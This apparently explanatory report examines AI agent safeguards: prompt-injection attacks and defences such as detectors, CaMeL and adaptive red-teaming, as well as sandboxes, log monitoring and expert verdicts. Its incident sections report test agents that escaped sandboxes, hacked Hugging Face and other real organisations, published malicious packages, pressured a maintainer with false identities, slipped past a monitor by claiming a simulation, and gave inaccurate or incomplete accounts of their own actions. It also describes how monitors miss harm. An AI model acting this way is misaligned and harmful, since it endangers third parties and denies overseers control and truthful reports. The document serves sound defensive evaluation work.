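There is less evidence that the check itself improved. The Apollo retest is the only published before-and-after comparison. The 11% miss rate on the testers' planted commands is lower than March's 17%, but it comes from different actions and lies well within the 9% to 30% interval. The August announcement gives no new results for overeager actions or requests with unclear limits, although misjudged consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in March. In November, Yang and colleagues recorded 13 misses in 24,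 which suggests that this weakness remained after auto mode became the default.

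## Testing agents with hostile content

An agent that misjudges consent can cause damage even when everyone involved means well. Agents that read web pages, emails and shared files also face prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in that content. Because attackers can keep trying, tests for prompt injections need different methods from tests for accidents.

### Why agents confuse data with instructions

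A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page the agent has opened as one sequence of tokens. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system has no clear boundary between trusted instructions and outside data. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards institute, NIST.) Databases once had the same weakness, and programmers dealt with it by sending commands and data separately. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known way to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data.

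An agent can't ignore all the text it reads, because users often want it to act on that text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to change an address to one the user types in leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the payee to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the actions themselves to the list. Standard attacks on an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older model, succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more precise kinds of request.

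### Detecting hostile text

One defence is a detector that reads each page or file and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. Most pages are harmless, so false alarms matter as much as with any other detector. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with about 1.1 million pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious text patterns had flagged while a browser agent was in use. Three language models then voted on each page and found an injection in only 5.3%.

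The finished test has 38,675 pairs of pages. The two pages in a pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well by recognising the topic or the layout. These are the results for pages in HTML, the code in which web pages are written, with miss rates calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates:

| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
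| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained on such pairs | about 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20% | 4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard does best, but it was trained on the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages. Even at its low false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 50 clean pages has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Filters that delete what they flag can also disrupt legitimate tasks. In the AutoDojo tests, two such filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half because they removed text that the agent needed.

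Chen and colleagues found that some models followed injections during a task even though they recognised the same ones when asked to look for them. This is a reason to run detection as a separate step instead of relying on the agent to notice them.

Willison has a more basic objection to detectors. He argues that catching 99% of attacks is inadequate for security because attackers will look for the other 1%.

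### Limiting what the agent can do

The other kind of defence assumes that some hostile text will get through, and limits what that text can make the agent do. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by splitting the agent between two models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which works as follows:

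1. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted content. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a summary.
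4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a set of security policies and allows or refuses the call.

In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent doesn't carry it out, because the planning model never receives the instruction and the program has no forwarding step. The hostile text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL needs policies as well as two models. A policy might require the user's approval before the reminder goes to anyone who isn't a known contact.

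*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control flow integrity. Untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, however persuasive it is, but it can supply false values and affect which planned branch the program takes. Policies can block some of these attacks, but someone has to write and maintain the policies. Policies that refer decisions to the user also bring back the problem of people approving without reading.

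The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that if one agent copies outside text into a request to another, the second agent's planning model treats that text as its user's instructions. Across five models, standard attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when an extended version also kept outside text out of the requests between agents. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter's labels, and other researchers have found cases where the interpreter treats a value as trusted even though that value depends on untrusted data.

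CaMeL completes fewer tasks because it has to plan before it sees any data. If a file reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planning model anticipated. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost with no attacks present, using teams of agents on two sets of tasks:

| Model | Industrial equipment: no CaMeL | With CaMeL | Office, banking and travel: no CaMeL | With CaMeL |
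|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

On average, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by about 22 percentage points on the first set and 24 on the second. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, generally lost less, though Fable 5 still lost 21 points on the industrial tasks. These runs used no security policies, so a company that adds them may see a larger drop. For agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, the version that Foerster and colleagues built kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

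### How a test is built

A test scenario has a legitimate task, a place where an attacker could plausibly write, a harmful action the attacker wants, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo, a widely used public test from ETH Zurich, simulates office software, Slack messaging, banking and travel booking. It counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

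How a test defines a successful attack can greatly change the result. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its published attack success rate is 8.5%. For a leaked password, the 16% figure is more relevant, because the attacker has the password whether or not the user finds out.

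The number of attempts also matters, since an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt, and 80% when an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in 25 attempts. Nearly every attack would have worked at least once if each attempt had an independent 57% chance, so at least one attack must have had a low chance of working even when repeated. CAISI also recommends reporting each kind of harm separately, because an average gives the same weight to a harmless email as to the theft of a user's files.

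Finally, a report has to state whether the test was fixed or adaptive. In many adaptive tests, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the system responds.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. The evaluation used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would do irreversible harm in real use, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

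| Agent and mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Auto mode checks actions and also scans tool results to warn the agent about likely injections. But the zero result is weak evidence that either safeguard works, because the newest Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode. With permission checks off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, or about 2 in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Codex's Auto-review had far more successful attacks to prevent, and it reduced them by about 69% compared with Full Access.

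The true rate could also be higher than zero successes in 720 attempts might suggest. By the rule of three, if the attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be below 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, and a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. If the ten runs always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between the two. It would be easier to estimate if Anthropic's announcement showed how Codex's 42 successes were distributed across scenarios, since they could come from as few as five or as many as 42.

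Either limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. These attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so all the models in the comparison faced them for the first time. This choice could have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage if they share weaknesses with Opus 4.7, or favoured them if Anthropic trained them to resist attacks that worked on it. Nobody revised an attack after seeing auto mode block it.

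The comparison with Codex has other limits. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, which left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results should therefore be read as measuring the underlying models. It also says that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, which could change the results.

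### Attacks designed for the system

Adaptive tests usually give higher attack success rates because developers can train and tune a system against known attacks, while a real attacker can look for whatever weaknesses remain. In an early example from January 2025, CAISI found that the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time against the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on different tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the user's situation.

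Ma and colleagues automated this kind of search. In AutoDojo, a language model proposes an attack, learns only how often it succeeded, and revises it over six rounds. These are the success rates against a GPT-4o-mini agent with four defences:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
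| DRIFT (limits actions, with a model as judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard would look perfect in a fixed test. Defences that limit an agent's actions held up better, because rewording an attack does not give the agent permission to do more. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call. An adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

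A low rate like this can also mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a defence with an automated attacker that almost never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that the attacker's failure is not evidence of robustness, and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

Newer models are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that injections from their collection succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when used unchanged. After an automated attacker revised the injections using feedback from each agent, they succeeded in 78.8% of cases on average and in 95.4% for the most vulnerable agent. These rates count every case in which the search eventually found a working attack, so they are not comparable with rates for single attempts.

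The two measures differed widely in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. The most robust, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in only 0.5% of attempts, but participants eventually beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, among other advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are valuable because tests have to change as attackers do. Gray Swan, the security company that organised the contest, has repeated it several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

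Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a security researcher got past auto mode in August 2026 with an attack aimed at it. This is compatible with the zero result in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which covered 72 scenarios with attacks optimised against a different model. Anthropic claims that auto mode reduces risk for most users, and states in its announcement that the mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk".

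## Isolating an agent and reviewing its logs

An action check has to recognise a harmful action to stop it. A sandbox makes some actions impossible whatever the agent's reason for attempting them, so it doesn't have to recognise harm. Log review can show afterwards what the agent did with the access it had.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can limit which files an agent reads or changes, which network addresses it contacts, and which credentials, such as passwords and access keys, it can use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so Anthropic's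 model-based defences had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that blocked the outgoing connection or kept the file out of reach would have prevented the leak every time.

A fixed boundary also holds up better against repeated attempts than an imperfect check does. An agent that tries enough different approaches will probably get past the check, but a blocked connection stays blocked however many times the agent tries. If the boundary has a gap, though, any agent that finds it can use it every time.

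Anthropic uses three designs, depending on how much access the product needs and how well its users can judge a command:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai (chat) | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | None of the user's own files | No lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, inside limits set by the operating system | Can read files, but change only those in the project folder; no network by default | The user has to judge exceptions |
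| Claude Cowork (office work) | A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one | The folder the user selects and a settings folder | Slower start, and security software cannot see inside |

The limits can also make an agent more convenient, because actions within them don't need approval. Claude Code's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. But an agent without a network connection cannot download a software package or send an email, and each exception to the limits restores some of the risk.

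Isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for it. Companies that tried Cowork asked why their security software could not inspect its virtual machine. The boundary that confined Claude also blocked the software. In response, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm within its limits. An agent in Cowork can still ruin the folder that the user selected. Data can also leave through a permitted connection, which an outside researcher demonstrated using a connection that Cowork needs to work. The sandbox had checked only the traffic's destination, and Anthropic changed it to also check whose account the traffic belonged to. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software worked across its products, but the parts it had built itself failed.

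Anthropic is unusual in publishing this much detail. Willison (2026) praised its account and complained that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them.

### Three failures of isolation in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. These tests typically require an agent to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking in released products.

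| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | Unknown software flaws | Misconfigured test environment | Internet access given on purpose |
| What the testers believed | The agents could install software packages but not reach the internet | The agents had no internet access | The agents would use the internet to download tools |
| What was true | Flaws in the package service opened a way to the internet | The internet connection was open | Some agents used it to target real people and organisations |
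| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its own models after a security alert | A search of old transcripts | An alert about unusual data transfers |
| Models responsible | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. Those checks could not rule out unknown flaws, and the agents found several, in effect putting the sandbox through an adaptive test it had not faced before. The difficulty of the tasks probably contributed. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from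 a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew where the agents came from. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. One of its teams had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or their significance. They had the service repaired and let the tests restart, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

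Anthropic's agents reached the internet without having to find a flaw, because the test environment was connected to it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environment. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into another organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

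AISI's *Incident Report* says that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. But the agents had permission to use the internet, and in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 actions beyond their task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

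The remedies differ because the failures had different causes. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before a test would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection, but not OpenAI's unknown flaws. At AISI, it would only have confirmed what the testers intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, state in the prompt what the agent must not touch, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.

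Ordinary products have more layers of safeguards than these tests had. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic reported in September that the filters against hacking in one of its released models would have blocked its first three incidents. Both results come from the companies themselves and were produced in hindsight, but they are a reason not to apply the rates from these tests to everyday use.

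### How a log review works

A log review usually has several stages:

1. The software that runs the agent saves a transcript containing the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
2. The reviewers choose which transcripts to examine.
3. A fast, simple filter picks out those with possible signs of trouble.
4. A language model reads these and flags the suspicious ones.
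5. A person reads the flagged transcripts and decides what to do.

A harmful run comes to someone's attention only if it passes every stage, so the stages' success rates multiply. Suppose a company examines half its transcripts, the filter keeps 90% of the harmful ones, the model flags 80% of those, and the person recognises 90% of what the model flags. The review then catches 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32%, although no stage after the first misses more than a fifth of the harmful runs that reach it. OpenAI's experience in May suggests a sixth stage, in which the person who sees the problem has to get someone with authority to act on it.

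Anthropic's search for incidents shows how such a review can fail. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. The failure therefore came at the second stage, because the search had left out the transcript that even a perfect reader would have needed to find the incident.

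Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Reading these at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

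The first search missed one of the four incidents now known, a miss rate of 25% (95% Wilson interval about 5% to 70%). This rate leaves out any incident that both searches missed. The second search found all four, but they were not a fair sample because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. Even with a fair sample, finding four out of four would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. A better estimate would require planting realistic incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the full search found.

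The wider search is still good evidence that incidents like the known four were not common, because a scan of this size would very probably have found more of them if they had been. It is much weaker evidence about rare incidents that look different. The first stage selected transcripts by signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find, for example, an agent that damaged internal files. Claude was also reading the work of other Claude models, which could make it more likely to accept their mistakes. And the result covers only incidents at least as severe as those already known.

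Even a perfect search would have come late. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened.

### Routine monitoring

Companies also review logs continuously, not only after an incident. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two monitors that read records of its internal use of Claude after the fact. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal security blog, they read everything from the most common agent tools when the model reasons at length, but as little as 0.02% of some other traffic. People review about 50 cases a week. At 0.02%, a harmful transcript has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being read, however good the monitor is.

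Anthropic tests its monitors on artificial records of attacks and reports how often the monitors flag them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that this covers only part of the process, because later filters can discard a flagged transcript. Anthropic does not say how many of the artificial attacks would have reached a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, the monitor could still miss everything subtle. The paper recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of use and the share of artificial attacks that reach human review. According to the paper, no other companies are known to have published anything about such monitoring.

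In September, Anthropic tested part of the system from its risk report on the first three incidents. It also tested auto mode:

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the log monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

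Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also a language model, passed the actions because of this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%. Auto mode never receives an agent's explanations, which may be why it did so much better on this incident.

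But removing the reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because in the internal research model's incident the reasoning revealed the harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a miss rate for either system. METR, which had access to examples withheld from the public, concluded in October that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

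Monitors can't review activity that wasn't logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single setting switched off both blocking and logging for eleven months. Anyone who relies on log review should therefore check regularly that the logs exist, for instance by running a harmless test action and looking for it in the logs.

Since the incidents, both companies have changed some of their monitoring to catch problems sooner. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models during all training and testing with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has added a program to its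 tests that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the program reliably catches the behaviour in its incidents, but it built the program after learning about most of them, so this is weak evidence that the program would catch new kinds of failure.

### An agent's account of its own work

Reading an agent's final summary or asking it what it did is quick but can be misleading, as Anthropic's investigation shows. In July, the company said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the model. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said.

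Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

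Opus 4.7's answers depended on the wording of the question. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system, the model wrongly answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

Everyday reports can mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. If a user asks an agent to compare twelve monthly accounts and one is missing, the agent might summarize the other eleven without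 mentioning the gap.

The parts of a transcript deserve different amounts of trust because the model writes the reasoning and the final summary, while the surrounding software records the tool calls and their results. If the summary covers twelve accounts, the record should show the agent opening twelve files. A user can check that in a minute without relying on the agent to be honest or to understand what it did.

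## How expert verdicts changed from 2024 to 2026

Most people who depend on these safeguards rely on verdicts published by panels of scientists, outside evaluators or the developers, instead of testing the safeguards themselves. These verdicts have changed a lot since 2024, and some of the changes have little to do with whether the safeguards improved.

### How to read a published verdict

A reader judging a verdict needs to know who gave it, on what evidence, about which models, and as of what date. All four are easy to find for METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that its models pose a low risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The risk report covers models as of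 15 July, three months before the review came out.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but none to the conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, because if a company blocked its worst reviews, the published ones would be more favourable than reviewers' opinions as a whole. This review is critical enough to suggest that Anthropic does not use its veto that way, but readers cannot tell how many reviews never appeared.

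Giving evaluators more access does not always give readers more evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the November assessment have to take more on trust than readers of the October review, whose reviewers saw less but could publish all of their reasoning. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that redacting it makes METR's work hard to verify.

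The date of a verdict matters because models improve quickly. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, they double every three and a half months, and a figure that is six months old when a report appears is less than a third of the current one.

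### The International AI Safety Report

The broadest verdicts come from the International AI Safety Report, which governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

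| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | A line of development that would reduce human oversight | Most are not yet reliable enough for widespread use | Reliable on some programming tasks that take a person half an hour |
| Hallucination | Models cannot reliably avoid false statements | Known cases of harm, but little evidence of how common they are | Less likely than before, but still too common for critical uses |
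| Bias | A risk in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending | Still a risk; reducing it can conflict with accuracy or privacy | Outside the scope |

The verdict on agents changed most and is now the most clearly out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer "about half an hour", up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. By June, METR (2026) reported that agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks, such as recreating a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code.

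Rebuilding a program probably suits agents unusually well, because the original's behaviour gives them a clear standard to match. The jump from half an hour to weeks therefore exaggerates their progress on ordinary work, where the goal is often vague. The half-hour figure also covers tasks that agents complete reliably, while the figure of weeks covers tasks that they can complete, but not necessarily reliably. Even so, the half-hour figure is no longer a good guide to what agents can do.

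A user can't tell from either figure how long to leave an agent unsupervised. METR explains that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. An agent might take two minutes to finish a task that takes a person half an hour. It might also delete a colleague's files along the way, and that would not necessarily lower its score on a test of task completion.

Later results on hallucination mostly support the February verdict. Over the following year, the guessing rates Artificial Analysis measured fell for the leading models from both Google and OpenAI. Google's rate fell from 88% to 11%. The firm changed its questions in between, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. OpenAI's rate fell much less, so a general statement about hallucination is a poor guide to any one product.

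Bengio and colleagues also concluded that no combination of current methods ensures the reliability needed in critical domains. Nothing published since overturns this conclusion. Even the top model in Artificial Analysis's test gets about 12% of the questions wrong. With search tools and easier questions, the error rate in a hospital or law firm could be much lower, but someone would have to measure it there.

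They judged that attacks succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. The success rate now depends on the kind of attack. Claude models running with auto mode resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, so "relatively high" is out of date for that test. It is an understatement for the adaptive attacker that Chen and colleagues used, which eventually succeeded in most cases.

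The February edition gives no verdict on bias. It covers only risks that arise from the most capable AI, and a footnote lists bias among the subjects dropped since the 2025 edition. The omission is not evidence that bias has decreased. The January 2025 verdict remains the latest in the series, although developers have replaced nearly all the models it described. Newer tests still find bias in places. For example, some models from early 2026 tend to guess from a person's age.

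In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", because models more often recognise that they are in a test, or find loopholes in it. That warning has since become more pressing. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026, METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work autonomously on software tasks, but was unable to.

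### The Singapore Consensus and the AI Agent Index

The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for future research, so it contains fewer direct verdicts on current safeguards. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), published in July 2026. The 2025 edition had divided the field into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures that get past all three, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

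The larger change is that agents now have their own companion report. It sets out ten principles: least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Several correspond to safeguards companies already use. Sandboxes help enforce least privilege, logs make auditing possible, and approval prompts are one form of human oversight.

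Casper and Mindermann report that the evidence behind the ten principles is uneven. Some principles are easier to put into practice and have tools that work across different products. Others are still being researched, especially those concerning multi-agent systems and the outside components that agents depend on. A company could therefore follow all ten and still have little evidence that some of them work. This is a reason to ask for test results on each principle, because a general statement of compliance would not show which ones have good evidence behind them.

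They also write that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't help much if developers lack incentives to use them. The first claim only partly fits the escapes and break-ins disclosed that summer. A simple check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's sandbox.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with the developers. Of the 13 agents they placed at frontier levels of autonomy, only 4 had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Among all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing.

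Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, and some of those results may be good, but a buyer can't use unpublished results or tell a private test from no test at all. The bar for being counted is also low, because any published evaluation qualifies, whether it is a fixed list of twenty attacks or a large adaptive test. The index doesn't include products released in 2026, so the counts may have changed since.

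Companies publish safety plans more readily than safety test results. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks from more capable models. Most of these efforts are voluntary. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading laboratories consistently report scores on capability tests but not on most safety benchmarks.

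These documents share some contributors. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper helped write both and also co-wrote the AI Agent Index. Sören Mindermann was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and advised Bengio on the International AI Safety Report. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and each document has many other contributors, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

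### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

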